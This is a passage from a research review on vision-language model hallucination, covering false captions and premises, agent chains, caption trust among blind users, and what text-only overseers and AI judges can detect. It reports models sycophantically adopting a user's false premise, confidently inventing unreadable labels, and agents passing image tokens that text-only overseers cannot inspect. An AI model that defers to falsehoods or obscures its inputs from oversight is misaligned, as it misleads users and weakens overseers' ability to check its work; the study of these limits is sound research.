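| GPT-4V | 60.5 | – | – | 52.0 | 23.3 |

The true descriptions and irrelevant exchanges were controls. An irrelevant exchange lowered accuracy only a little, so a longer conversation can't explain the collapse with false descriptions. A true description raised accuracy a lot. The models relied on the text whether or not it was true. CogVLM had the highest accuracy of these models with true descriptions (93.2%) and the lowest with false ones (2.6%).

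The descriptions misled GPT-4V more often than its fall of 8.5 points suggests. Counting wrong answers of any kind, it missed 28% of the questions it had answered correctly without the descriptions, a loss of about 17 points. It made up half of this loss by correctly answering questions it had missed before. One likely reason is that it refused to answer about 12% of the questions when it had only the image, and refused less often in the longer conversation.

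When the description added an object that wasn't in the image, the flip rate was close to 100% for some models. The models more often stayed correct when the false statement was about how objects were related. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the models' tendency to give positive answers, the same bias that POPE revealed.

These descriptions are a severe test, because ChatGPT wrote each one to contradict the answer to a particular question. But in a smaller trial, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 describe images themselves, then asked them about the details they had hallucinated. On questions the models could answer correctly without the description, more than 59% of their answers with it matched the hallucination.

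The earlier calculation of spoiled answers assumed that a reasoner relies on an invented detail 80% of the time when a question involves it. Replacing that figure with the flip rate gives a rough idea of how much the image helps. LLaVA-1.5's flip rate of 78% is about the same, even though the model could see the image. With GPT-4V's 23%, and everything else unchanged, inventions would spoil about 2% of answers instead of 7%.

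Simply telling the models to use the image didn't help. When Zhong and colleagues added "Please answer the question based on the given image", LLaVA-1.5's accuracy after a false description went from 15.0% to 13.4%. They had more success with a method called Residual Visual Decoding, which runs the model a second time without the earlier conversation and combines the two sets of scores for each possible next word:

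$$\text{score} = \alpha \, s(\text{image, question}) + (1-\alpha)\, s(\text{image, conversation, question})$$

The weight α is larger when the image makes a big difference to the model's prediction. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to 32.8%, still less than half its accuracy with the image alone, and lowered its flip rate to 54%.

### A false premise in a longer conversation

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, extended the test to conversations of six turns. They built 4,992 conversations about real photographs and tested 11 models on 2,000 of them. Each conversation follows the same plan:

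1. The user asks a basic question, such as what an object is or how many there are.
2. The user asks about details such as colour or position.
3. The user asks a question that assumes something false, for example why an absent dog is running.
4. The user refers back to the false detail with a word such as "it".
5. The user asks for a conclusion that depends on the false detail.
6. The user tells the model to look closely at the image again.

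At turns 3 to 5, the model has to reject the false detail instead of building on it. The table shows accuracy at each turn for six of the models.

| Model | Turn 1 (%) | Turn 2 (%) | Turn 3 (%) | Turn 4 (%) | Turn 5 (%) | Turn 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0 | 33.3 | 57.0 | 26.7 | 9.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
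| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 37.5 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 76.4 |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 78.3 |

All six models had similar accuracy at turn 1, but by turn 5 it ranged from 0.5% to 65%. Skill at reading an image is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model resists a false premise. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the false premise about half the time when the user introduced it, but only 11% of its answers were correct two turns later. It answered turns 3, 4 and 5 all correctly in 3% of conversations, compared with 23% for GPT-5, 37% for Kimi K2.5 and 42% for Seed-1.6.

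Nearly all the models recovered when the user told them to look again. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 11% to 74%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models had not lost the information in the image, but the text of the conversation had suppressed it. This is plausible because the models could still use the image at turn 6. But nine of the 11 models did better at turn 6 than they had at turn 1, before anything had gone wrong. The last question may be easier than the first, or the instruction may serve as a hint that an earlier answer was wrong.

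Differences between the models probably explain part of the apparent conflict between this recovery and the failure of the instruction that Zhong and colleagues tried. They tested it only on early open models, including LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-1.5 recovered to just 33% in MM-Snowball. The wording also differed. "Look closely at the image again" implies that the first look was inadequate, while "based on the given image" gives a model no reason to distrust what it has already written.

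MM-Snowball compares different questions at different turns, a weakness that MMHalSnowball avoids. Accuracy fell sharply at turn 2, before the main false premise. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the conversation so far, but turn 2 also asks about finer details, which are harder to see. Harder questions could also explain some of the decline at turns 4 and 5. When Jiang and colleagues removed turn 1 or turn 2, the same pattern appeared earlier in the conversation, so it doesn't depend on the exact number of turns. However, this test doesn't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the questions.

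GPT-5 graded the answers and was also one of the models being compared. Its grades had a correlation above 0.85 with those of three human experts, but that doesn't rule out some bias towards its own answers. If there was such a bias, it didn't put GPT-5 ahead of Kimi K2.5 or Seed-1.6 at turn 5.

The most important difference between MM-Snowball and a caption pipeline is that the user supplies the falsehood in MM-Snowball. A model might accept it to agree with the user (sycophancy) rather than because it trusts text in general. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) lists signs of sycophancy in a model's written reasoning, such as reaching the correct answer from the image and then switching to the user's wrong answer without citing new visual evidence, or treating the user's belief as a reason to doubt its own reading of the image. A reasoner might defer less to another module's caption than to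 a person, so MM-Snowball's figures may not apply to pipelines. MMHalSnowball is closer to a pipeline because its false statement appears in a description of the image.

Jiang and colleagues also propose a remedy, Conflict-Aware Visual Rectification. When the model is uncertain, the method feeds information from the image back into the model's middle layers. It also mixes in predictions made without the conversation, much as Residual Visual Decoding does. The method had almost no effect at turn 5, where the decline is worst, although they write that it significantly flattens the decline. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at that turn rose from 0.50% to 0.65%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 3.15% to 3.50%. In 2,000 conversations, that is three more correct answers for LLaVA-1.5 and seven more for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

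Residual Visual Decoding did no better in these conversations, although it had more than doubled LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in MMHalSnowball. Ignoring the earlier conversation probably can't help much when the question is based on the falsehood. If a user asks why a nonexistent dog is running, the dog is still in the question after the method removes everything before it.

### Chains in which every agent has the image

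Yu and colleagues ran chains of agents in which every agent had the image. Performance still began to decline at around five turns, and after 20 turns it was worse than a single agent's.

Yu and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention. The average attention to the image fell from 0.165 at the first turn to 0.099 at the tenth and 0.063 at the twentieth, a drop of 62%. The attention shifted to the instructions, which include what earlier agents wrote. They conclude that later agents largely ignore the image and rely on the text.

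This evidence is only correlational. The shares of attention add up to 1, and the text grows with every turn, so the image's share would tend to fall even if the model used the image just as well. Something else that increases as the chain grows could also cause the errors, such as the number of false statements in the text.

A second experiment removed some of the model's image tokens, the lists of numbers that represent an image. Yu and colleagues identified a small group of these tokens that receive a peak of attention in the model's middle layers and tend to lie on the objects relevant to the question. Removing a quarter of this group in the middle layers lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's POPE score from 85.2 to 52.9, while removing randomly chosen tokens at the same rate lowered it only to 78.9. The tokens with the peak are therefore important for reading an image. They also become rarer along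 the chain, from 1.22% of image tokens at the first turn to 0.10% at the twentieth, but the experiment doesn't show that this decline makes hallucinations spread.

The remedy, ViF, passes these tokens from one agent to the next along with the text. A small added network first combines them with the instructions, so that the next agent receives the parts of the image that mattered for the task. In the middle layers, ViF also shifts attention away from the instructions and the least active image tokens and toward the other image tokens.

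ViF produced consistent but modest gains. For six models with about 7 billion parameters, it improved average results on eight tests by 2.4% to 3.8%, depending on the model and how the agents were connected. Four larger models improved by 3.6% to 4.4%. In one arrangement, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's POPE score rose from 91.0 to 93.3, but LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR score worsened slightly in two of the four arrangements. The method made the chains up to about 13% slower.

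Yu and colleagues devised a score for how much agents hallucinate and how far the hallucinations spread, and ViF reduced it by 34% to 40%. However, a lower score doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Without ViF, hallucinations on POPE spread more when LLaVA-NeXT-7B's agents were arranged in a circle than in layers (29.1 against 21.5), but the circle had the higher POPE score (91.0 against 87.0).

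These gains are some evidence that agents need better access to the image, since remedies designed for single models slightly lowered average results in the same chains. ViF also makes oversight harder, because a text-only overseer can't read the image tokens the agents pass to one another.

In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), which studied a sequence of language models, hallucination decreased at every step, but so did factual accuracy and response quality. The later models seem to have removed true information along with the false. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that hallucinations grew in networks of language models when conditions were adversarial or the agents had many connections. Both papers concern text-only agents, which suggests that a chain can correct or amplify errors without any change in how its members use an image.

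### When a hallucinated caption raises accuracy

*HIVE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models often answered more questions correctly with a hallucinated caption than with a faithful one, which seems to contradict the findings above. GPT-4o correctly judged whether skin lesions were malignant 64% of the time with faithful captions and 76% of the time with hallucinated ones.

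He and colleagues had a model write several captions of each image with the same prompt and settings. Three automated checkers classified each caption as faithful or hallucinated by majority vote. A second model then received the image, one of the captions and a yes-or-no question. The table shows how many points higher or lower the second model's accuracy was with hallucinated captions than with faithful ones.

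| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (GQA) | +2.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Robot grasping | +2.5 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| Skin lesions | +11.8 | +6.8 | +0.7 | +16.9 |
| Tomato leaf diseases | +14.7 | +17.2 | +8.3 | +9.8 |

He et al. think hallucinated details can act as useful hypotheses when an image is ambiguous. In one example, the faithful caption described a lesion's asymmetry and irregular borders, and the model wrongly concluded it was malignant. The hallucinated caption mentioned blood vessels that weren't clearly there. This pointed the model towards a common harmless growth, and it correctly answered that the lesion was benign.

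The reasoner in these experiments could always use the image along with the caption, so the results don't show that hallucinations would help a text-only reasoner. They also don't show that a hallucinated caption is better than no caption, because the main results compare only the two kinds of caption.

The definition of hallucination used by He and colleagues also matters, because it includes speculative details that the image can't confirm, some of which may be true. If a caption correctly guessed that a leaf had late blight, the checkers might label it hallucinated because they couldn't verify the guess. The checkers agreed with human labels for about 84% of 180 captions. If their mistakes were random, they would usually make the difference between the groups look smaller. But if the checkers tended to reject captions that give a definite diagnosis, the "hallucinated" group would contain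 more of the most useful captions. Accepting captions at random, as a control, produced no significant difference, so the checkers' labels did matter, but this control can't establish why.

The gains also depended heavily on the captioner's sampling temperature (higher temperatures make the choice of words more random). Hallucinated captions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on skin lesions by 11.8 points at 0.6, the temperature used for the main results, and by 3.7 points at 0.9, but lowered it by 5.1 points at 0.3. The effect also changed with caption length. The hallucinated captions lowered accuracy by 2.1 points with a limit of 128 tokens and by 0.5 points with a limit of 1,024. For both skin lesions and tomato leaves, the main results come from the temperature and length with the largest gain.

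A change in how often the model answers yes could also explain part of the effect, as with some remedies tested on POPE. If the model had been classifying too many lesions as malignant, a caption that makes every lesion sound less dangerous would raise accuracy. The accuracy figures alone can't rule this out.

He and colleagues tried to show that the hallucinated details were responsible. They took cases in which the model was correct only with the hallucinated caption, hid the hallucinated words that its reasoning relied on, and asked the model again. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 38% on skin lesions and 70% on tomato leaves. This is good evidence that the model used those words. But they selected cases where the hallucination had helped, so the results don't show how often it helps overall.

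Other checks gave mixed results. Two rewordings of the prompt reduced GPT-4o's gain on skin lesions to about 5 points. GPT-4o also did 3 to 4 points better on average with hallucinated captions on parts of two general tests, MMStar and MMBench. When He and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, hallucinated captions raised the middle model's accuracy by 9.4 points but lowered the smallest's by 6.2 and the largest's by 4.9. HIVE supports the limited conclusion that a caption with a false detail can still help a model that has the image, but nobody could count on this in advance.

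### What decides whether a model follows the text

These results fit together better if a model weighs the text against the image instead of trusting one of them. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested this idea in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, using 2,765 questions for which a passage of text supported one answer and an image supported another. Blurring the image moved the models towards the text's answer, and replacing random words in the text moved them towards the image's answer.

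A short formula predicted most of these choices:

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

The score *s* is positive if the model prefers the text's answer and negative if it prefers the image's. The evidence from the text, *e_T*, is how far the passage alone moves the model towards one of the answers, and *e_V* is the same for the image. The weights β are how much the model relies on each source when it has both, and π₀ is its preference when it has neither. Barua and colleagues estimated the weights from cases with at most one source degraded, then used them to predict the models' preferences in new cases with both degraded. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in a fourth's. A rule in which the model follows whichever source makes it more confident did much worse.

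A model can follow the text even if it gives more weight to the image, because the text can provide stronger evidence. On clean inputs, the text provided 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, because the text stated the answer while the model had to work it out from the image. Qwen3.5-4B gave text about two thirds as much weight as images. On questions about scanned documents, its text evidence was 1.44 times as strong as its image evidence. Multiplying this by the relative weight of 0.66 gives 0.95, so the image had slightly more influence. On photographs of real-world scenes, the evidence ratio was 2.88 and the relative weight was 0.675, so the text had 1.94 times as much influence as the image.

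Barua and colleagues didn't apply the formula to MMHalSnowball or HIVE, but it suggests why the results of those two differ. MMHalSnowball's descriptions always supported a specific false answer, so the text was strong evidence for that answer. A true description adds to the evidence from the image, which would explain why it helped so much. In HIVE, the captioner described the image without aiming at a particular answer, so its errors could support the right answer, the wrong one or neither.

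Text that doesn't answer the question has a much smaller effect, but it still causes some errors. In *MoGround* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions such as the colour of a flag in a painting, with a caption that didn't mention the colour. Of the questions each model had answered correctly from the image alone, adding the caption made InternVL3-8B get 3.4% wrong and LLaVA-1.5-7B 13.6%. In MMHalSnowball, where the description contradicted the answer, the equivalent figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 81%. The two tests use different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

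Models that read the images better were less easily distracted. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of −0.90 between accuracy with one source alone and distraction by the other, across models, kinds of image and directions of distraction. The average rate of distraction by captions was 11.3% on charts, 10.5% on medical scans and 6.8% on photographs. Training on examples with irrelevant text and images reduced distraction by 29% to 51% and lowered accuracy on standard tests by only 0.1 points. The training taught models to ignore irrelevant material, which is easier than recognising a relevant but false caption.

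### Results for newer models

Even without a misleading caption, a model can fail to follow the image because its own expectations also affect its answer. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) used images that contradict what a model expects, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Eleven open models gave the answer the image supported in 64% to 82% of such cases. They did so more often when the image was clear and when their expectation was weak, but these factors explained only a small part of the differences between images.

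These experiments test causes inside the models, unlike the attention measurements from agent chains. Vankadaru and DuTell found that a small set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the model, carry evidence from the image into the answer. Disabling 20 of them changed 2% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image, more than disabling random heads did. Strengthening them corrected only 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed the expectation. Cropping the image to the unexpected object made seven of the nine models tested significantly less likely to follow the image. Telling a model to look again may therefore help by changing how it uses the image, since a better view of the object is not enough.

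Three frontier models from 2026 in the same study, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also followed the image more often when it was clear. When only the unexpected object was visible, they kept the answer that matched the image in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 30% to 51% when they received a random crop of the same size. In these tests, the image conflicted with the model's expectations rather than with a false caption.

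*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) added two or three plausible false claims to the captions of charts from scientific papers and asked eight fairly recent models to describe the charts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly followed the chart where the caption contradicted it. Phi-4 Multimodal, a smaller model from Microsoft, followed the chart for only about 5% of the false claims.

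All eight models wrote better descriptions with these partly false captions than with no caption, according to a score that penalises both errors and omissions. The score rose from 60.9 to 70.9 out of 100 for Gemma-3-27B, and from 89.6 to 91.3 for GPT-5.2. The rest of the caption was true and drew the models' attention to things they would otherwise have left out. A reasoner that has the image can therefore benefit overall from an imperfect caption while still repeating some of its false claims.

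A reasoner that rejects a captioner's false statement about a legible label could still fail to recognise when a label is unreadable, and invent text for it. Oamen and colleagues blurred chart labels that couldn't be worked out from the rest of the chart, then asked models what the labels said. GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%. In one chart the blurred label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the chart.

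## What can an overseer tell from the caption and the reasoning alone?

Suppose a text-only overseer receives one caption, the user's question and the reasoner's written steps, and must decide whether to accept the answer. The overseer can't ask the captioner further questions or consult another model that has the image. The caption is again "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". If the captioner invented the fork, the overseer can detect the error only from the text or from prior knowledge.

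### Identical text, identical verdict

If the captioner writes the same caption for two photographs, one with a fork and one without, a text-only reasoner can't tell them apart. It may write the same steps and answer for both, in which case the overseer reads identical text for each. A check based only on that text must give both photographs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. This is true whether the checker is a careful person, a short program, or a language model far more capable than the captioner.

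Randomizing the check doesn't help. If it rejects the caption with probability *r*, it wrongly rejects the true caption with probability *r* and wrongly accepts the false one with probability 1 − *r*, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

In practice, one case is usually more common than the other. Let *p(T)* be the probability that the object is absent, given the text *T*. An overseer who accepts the text is wrong with probability *p(T)*, and one who rejects it is wrong with probability 1 − *p(T)*. The best policy is to choose the smaller risk each time. Averaged over all the texts that the overseer reads, the lowest error rate that any text-only check can reach is therefore

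$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(p(T),\; 1 - p(T)\big)\right]$$

Suppose the captioner writes the fork caption for 1,000 photographs, and 80 of them contain no fork. The most accurate policy available to an overseer is to accept every caption, which misses all 80 false ones. Rejecting every caption would catch those 80 but also lose 920 true ones. Rejecting 100 captions at random would catch about 8 false ones and lose about 92 true ones. With the 72 or so false captions it would miss, that makes about 164 errors.

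Accepting every caption may still be the wrong policy if missing an invented object does much more harm than rejecting a correct caption. In this example, rejecting everything is better once a miss does more than 11.5 times as much harm (920 divided by 80). A miss might do that much harm if the invented object is a medicine, but it is unlikely to if the object is a fork.

Real captions differ in wording, and the differences can hint at which captions are false without changing the overseer's verdict. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 captions mention the fork near the end of a long description, and 70 of these are false, compared with 10 of the other 500. A late mention then has a 14% chance of being false, instead of 2%. But 14% is far below half, so the most accurate verdict is to accept both groups, which misses all 80 invented forks. Knowing that late mentions are riskier mainly helps someone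 who can look at some of the photographs, since checking those 500 captions would find 70 of the 80.

The overseer can't learn the error rate from the captions either. Someone has to have compared a sample of similar captions with their photographs. The 8% in the example is realistic for short descriptions. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studied a description app that ran on GPT-4o and found at least one hallucination in about 8% of its one-sentence descriptions.

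If the reasoner also has the image, its steps can contain information that the caption lacks, such as a remark that no fork is visible. The formula still applies, but the overseer may then be able to decide more cases from the text alone.

### Errors that leave a trace in the text

The limit applies only to texts that fit both a true and a false account of the picture. Some errors make the text contradict itself. For example, a caption might describe an empty table and later mention a fork on it. One of the statements must be false, although the text doesn't show which. The reasoning can also contradict the caption. In Hossain and colleagues' pipeline, the language model answered that there was no person although the report listed two, and an overseer could have caught this.

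An overseer can also mark every object that appears in the reasoning but not in the caption. This would have caught the sandwich that the same pipeline's language model invented. A similar check on attributes would flag some true claims, such as GPT-3's correct guess that a bedroom's walls were white.

Other errors describe something that can't exist, such as a digital clock that reads 27:80. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people who regularly use AI apps to read text and describe their surroundings. Several correct misread letters almost without thinking. One knows that a web address ending in "dot corn" must end in "dot com", and another worked out that "Heetos" were Cheetos.

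An overseer can use outside knowledge to catch errors that sound plausible. One person whom Alharbi and colleagues interviewed used Be My AI, an app based on GPT-4, in a bar he or she knew well, and the app listed brands of tequila that the bar didn't sell. Someone who oversees a pipeline could check captions against a stock list or a floor plan in the same way, but such records can't reveal every error. For example, a stock list wouldn't show that a brand the bar sells was missing from the shelf in the photograph.

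Blind people can often check a description by touch as well, which an overseer at a desk cannot do. When an app described a package as possibly an ice pop, another interviewee felt the cellophane and recognised three corn cobs. A participant in *SceneScout* (2025), a study of AI descriptions of street views, said, "I don't trust nothing until I touch that pedestrian signal."

### Why plausibility is a poor guide

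An overseer with no records to consult might check whether the described scene is likely. This check tends to miss invented objects like the fork, because they come from the language prior and usually fit the scene.

The same check can reject true reports. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed a person who had worked in several schools and had used Be My AI in a staff room. The app reported a vending machine, which seemed wrong because none of the other staff rooms had had one. A passer-by confirmed that the machine was there.

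Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, mention a case in which plausibility does help. When a description places an accordion in a kitchen, blind readers recognise the mistake. But how suspicious an accordion should look depends on the captioner as well as on the rarity of accordions. Let *b* be the share of pictures that contain the object, *h* the chance that the captioner names it when it is there, and *a* the chance that the captioner names it when it is not. The probability that a mention is false is

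$$p = \frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b) + hb}$$

The table applies this formula to invented but reasonable numbers for photographs of kitchens.

| Object named | Pictures that contain it, *b* | Named when present, *h* | Named when absent, *a* | Chance that a mention is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 60% | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Accordion, captioner rarely invents it | 0.01% | 80% | 0.001% | 11% |
| Accordion, captioner invents it more often | 0.01% | 80% | 0.1% | 93% |

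A captioner that errs mainly by following its language prior will hardly ever write "accordion" in a kitchen caption unless the image gives it good reason to, so that mention is nearly as reliable as a mention of a fork. If the captioner often misreads shapes, however, it might mistake a dish rack for an accordion, and an overseer would be right to doubt the mention. An overseer who reads one caption doesn't know which kind of captioner wrote it.

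### How blind people judge captions

Blind people who use AI descriptions are text-only overseers in daily life, although they usually know more about their surroundings than a remote overseer would. As recently as October 2026, *Beyond Being Accurate* called it a fundamental problem that they can't independently check whether AI output about images is accurate.

*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* by MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) is an early study of how blind people cope with caption errors. The researchers first watched six blind or nearly blind Twitter users read 14 tweets containing pictures captioned by Microsoft software. Four captions were completely wrong, and another four left out important information. The researchers warned the participants that captions would sometimes be wrong, and some captions began with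 a phrase expressing uncertainty.

In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reconciled the caption with the tweet by imagining that the skateboarder was an older man. She had said that she trusted captions only 50% and had her daughter check pictures before she shared them, but she told the researchers that she would probably have shared this one.

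Another tweet asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's *David*, but the caption described a person with a tennis racquet. One participant suggested that the tennis player might be gay. Participants mostly explained the mismatch away, even though the captions didn't fit the tweets and openly expressed doubt. A plausible but false caption would have given them weaker clues that it was wrong.

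MacLeod and colleagues then tested whether rewording the captions would make readers more sceptical. They gave ten tweets to 100 blind and visually impaired people online, with each person randomly assigned one of four caption versions. The versions stressed either the chance that the caption was right or the chance that it was wrong, as a percentage or in words. For example, one group read that there was an 80% chance of a cat on a counter, and another that there was a 20% chance of a mistake.

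Average trust in the captions overall was 3.9 out of 5, with no significant difference between the versions. The wording did matter for the four captions that fitted their tweets badly, all of which were wrong. Average trust in these was 1.8 on a three-point scale when the wording stressed the chance of error and 2.0 when it stressed the chance of being right. People also found them less helpful for understanding the picture with the first wording, rating them 3.4 rather than 3.8 out of 5. Percentages and words worked about equally well.

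MacLeod and colleagues recommend wording that stresses possible error. But the same wording made people rate the four captions that did fit their tweets as more helpful, at 4.0 instead of 3.8, and at least two of those captions were also false. One described two otters as a bear in the water, and another described a plate of pasta with pesto and basil as broccoli. The warning seems to have encouraged people to judge a caption by how well it suited its context, which a false caption can do if it is plausible.

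The confidence figures didn't reliably separate true captions from false ones either. The software assigned a 94% chance to the broccoli and a 98% chance to a horse when the image actually showed an alligator on a golf course.

### Detail, doubt and misplaced trust

Later studies used vision-language models, whose descriptions are longer and more fluent. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people to rate answers that human experts, GPT-4V and Google's Gemini had written to questions about photographs. In a separate automatic test on 600 questions, Gemini's answers were 46% accurate and GPT-4V's were 68% accurate.

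Sighted people who saw the photographs gave Gemini's answers significantly lower marks for correctness and helpfulness. The blind raters, who judged how plausible the answers were, gave all three sources high marks, with an average of 0.84 out of 1. Giving them a short description of the photograph for some of the answers didn't change this pattern. The two groups were asked slightly different questions, because only people with the photograph could judge correctness directly.

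The blind raters said that details made an answer seem more correct and that expressions of uncertainty made it seem less correct. Gemini's answers were short but rarely expressed doubt. In the automatic test, Gemini declined to answer only 7% of the questions, although 38% were labeled unanswerable in the dataset. GPT-4V responded more often that a photograph was too blurred, which made the raters trust it somewhat less.

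Chen, Iyer and Pavel asked 15 blind people, some of whom could perceive light, to point out unreliable claims in descriptions of difficult pictures. When participants had a single description, they reported 0.53 claims per picture on average and rated the description's reliability at 5.78 out of 7. Across 45 readings, they reported 24 claims:

| What participants reported | Number of claims |
|---|---|
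| Factual errors | 7 |
| Speculation that the picture couldn't confirm | 11 |
| Claims that were neither wrong nor speculative | 5 |
| Matters of opinion | 1 |

They found far more errors when they could compare several descriptions of the same picture, so they must have missed many when they had only one.

Their reasons for reporting claims suggest why. They reported 13 of the 24 claims because the description lacked detail, and 5 because of hedged wording. Neither is a good way to find an invented object, which adds detail and is usually described without hedging. One participant considered the description of a chart very reliable because it sounded factual, although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. Participants based four reports on experience with earlier models, which, for example, often got numbers wrong. Such experience is more useful because it gives a reader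 some idea of the captioner's error rate, which a single caption can't.

People can miss many errors even when they have more information than the text. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, gave 12 blind and low-vision people 15 grocery products and an app that names objects. The participants worked at home and could handle the products and photograph them from different angles, but they identified only about half of the app's errors. When they repeated the task, they decided faster, but the share of errors they identified didn't change significantly.

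In a study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 20 blind and low-vision people used the GPT-4o app for two weeks at home, at work and while travelling, and could ask follow-up questions about each photograph. They rated their trust in the information at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and gave one of the two lowest marks to only 26 of 446 rated uses. They typically gave these low marks after acting on the information or asking a sighted person. Errors they noticed also lowered their satisfaction. One user had trouble while boarding a plane because the app gave the wrong seat number, and rated the experience 1 out of 5.

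This trust was reasonable for the first descriptions, 92% of which had no hallucination. But 22% of the answers to follow-up questions contained one, rising to 35% for questions about text and graphics. The errors were often small but serious, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. Users read the same confident prose in the descriptions and the answers. An overseer who has learned that a model describes scenes well could easily trust its reading of a medicine label just as much.

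The vision-language models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may make fewer errors. Professional overseers might also do better than users if they knew the measured error rate for each kind of question. But most users in these studies could draw on touch, memory or the people around them, while an overseer who receives only the text has none of these.

### AI judges that read only the text

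A language model acting as a judge can check far more captions than a person can for contradictions and unsupported steps, but it can't distinguish cases that produce the same text. Ahmed and colleagues' October 2026 work on mirages, in which models answer questions about images that are missing or wrong, provides some evidence on how such judges perform.

Two AI judges counted the mirages. One received only the model's response. The other also received the question, a caption of the image the model had actually been given, and a note of whether that image was valid. Human annotators labelled 420 responses without knowing the judges' verdicts. The last row of the table gives kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

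| | Judge of the response only | Judge with a caption of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mirages found (%) | 96.1 | 95.7 |
| Share of reported mirages that were real (%) | 48.3 | 60.4 |
| Agreement with people (kappa) | 0.47 | 0.63 |

The text-only judge found nearly every mirage, but more than half of its reports were false alarms. Comparing it with the better-informed judge doesn't isolate the effect of information about the image, because the better-informed judge also ran on a stronger model (GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-4o-mini) and had different instructions. The text-only judge also counted as mirages some answers that the other accepted because they accurately described the wrong image.

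The text-only judge's success at finding mirages is also less impressive than it looks, because Ahmed and colleagues calculated the mirage rate only from cases in which the image was blank or wrong. The judge searched for signs of uncertainty, and a confident answer is usually a mirage in those cases but may be correct when the image is valid. In one example, a model had to name the bright white structures that form an X in a medical image, and answered that they were probably vertebrae. It had received an image of a suitable kind but not the one the question was about, and a reader could not tell this from the answer alone.

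Before Ahmed and colleagues trained the models to decline, the text-only judge reported mirage rates of 70% to 98%, higher than the other judge's. After the training, the two judges nearly agreed. A trained model, which has the image, writes that it is blank or doesn't show what the question is about. Text-only oversight improved because the text now included this information.

A caption of the image was almost as useful to the better-informed judge as the image itself. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the captions with the images, 97.9% of the judge's verdicts on 12,000 responses stayed the same. A caption can easily show that an image is blank or belongs to another subject, but it is less certain to show that a fork is missing from a plate of food. The judge's caption could also mention a fork that isn't there.

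*The Cost of Language* (Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 report from NIST, the US standards institute, that lists monitoring deployed systems as an open challenge. The aim is to ensure that outputs rest on the intended evidence and don't merely look correct. According to Paruchuri and colleagues, existing methods generally need labelled data, human review or records designed for the task.

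### Finding the false premise afterwards

A caption pipeline leaves a record that people can search once they learn an answer was wrong. Suppose the tenant with the cat allergy visits the flat and the landlord confirms that no cat has ever lived there. An investigator can trace the answer back to the reasoning step about the current tenants' pet, then check whether the caption includes the words "and a cat". If it does, the captioner made the mistake; otherwise, the reasoner added the cat. A single vision-language model that answered the question directly might leave no such record.

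The investigator can then delete the mention of the cat from the caption and run the reasoner again. If the answer changes, the mention probably affected it. This test is better than reading the reasoner's steps, which may omit something that influenced the answer. If the agency reused the stored caption for other questions, a search will also find the other answers that depended on the cat. The investigator doesn't need the photograph for any of this, but could begin only because somebody knew the truth about the flat.

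It also depends on keeping the text in its original form. One person whom Alharbi and colleagues interviewed used Microsoft's Seeing AI app to read a work document that contained the date "10/01". The app announced that the paperwork was due by October 1st, but the date meant January 10th. A reader could have told from the original characters that the date was ambiguous, but not from the announcement.

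## What more can the overseer learn by questioning one captioner or comparing several?

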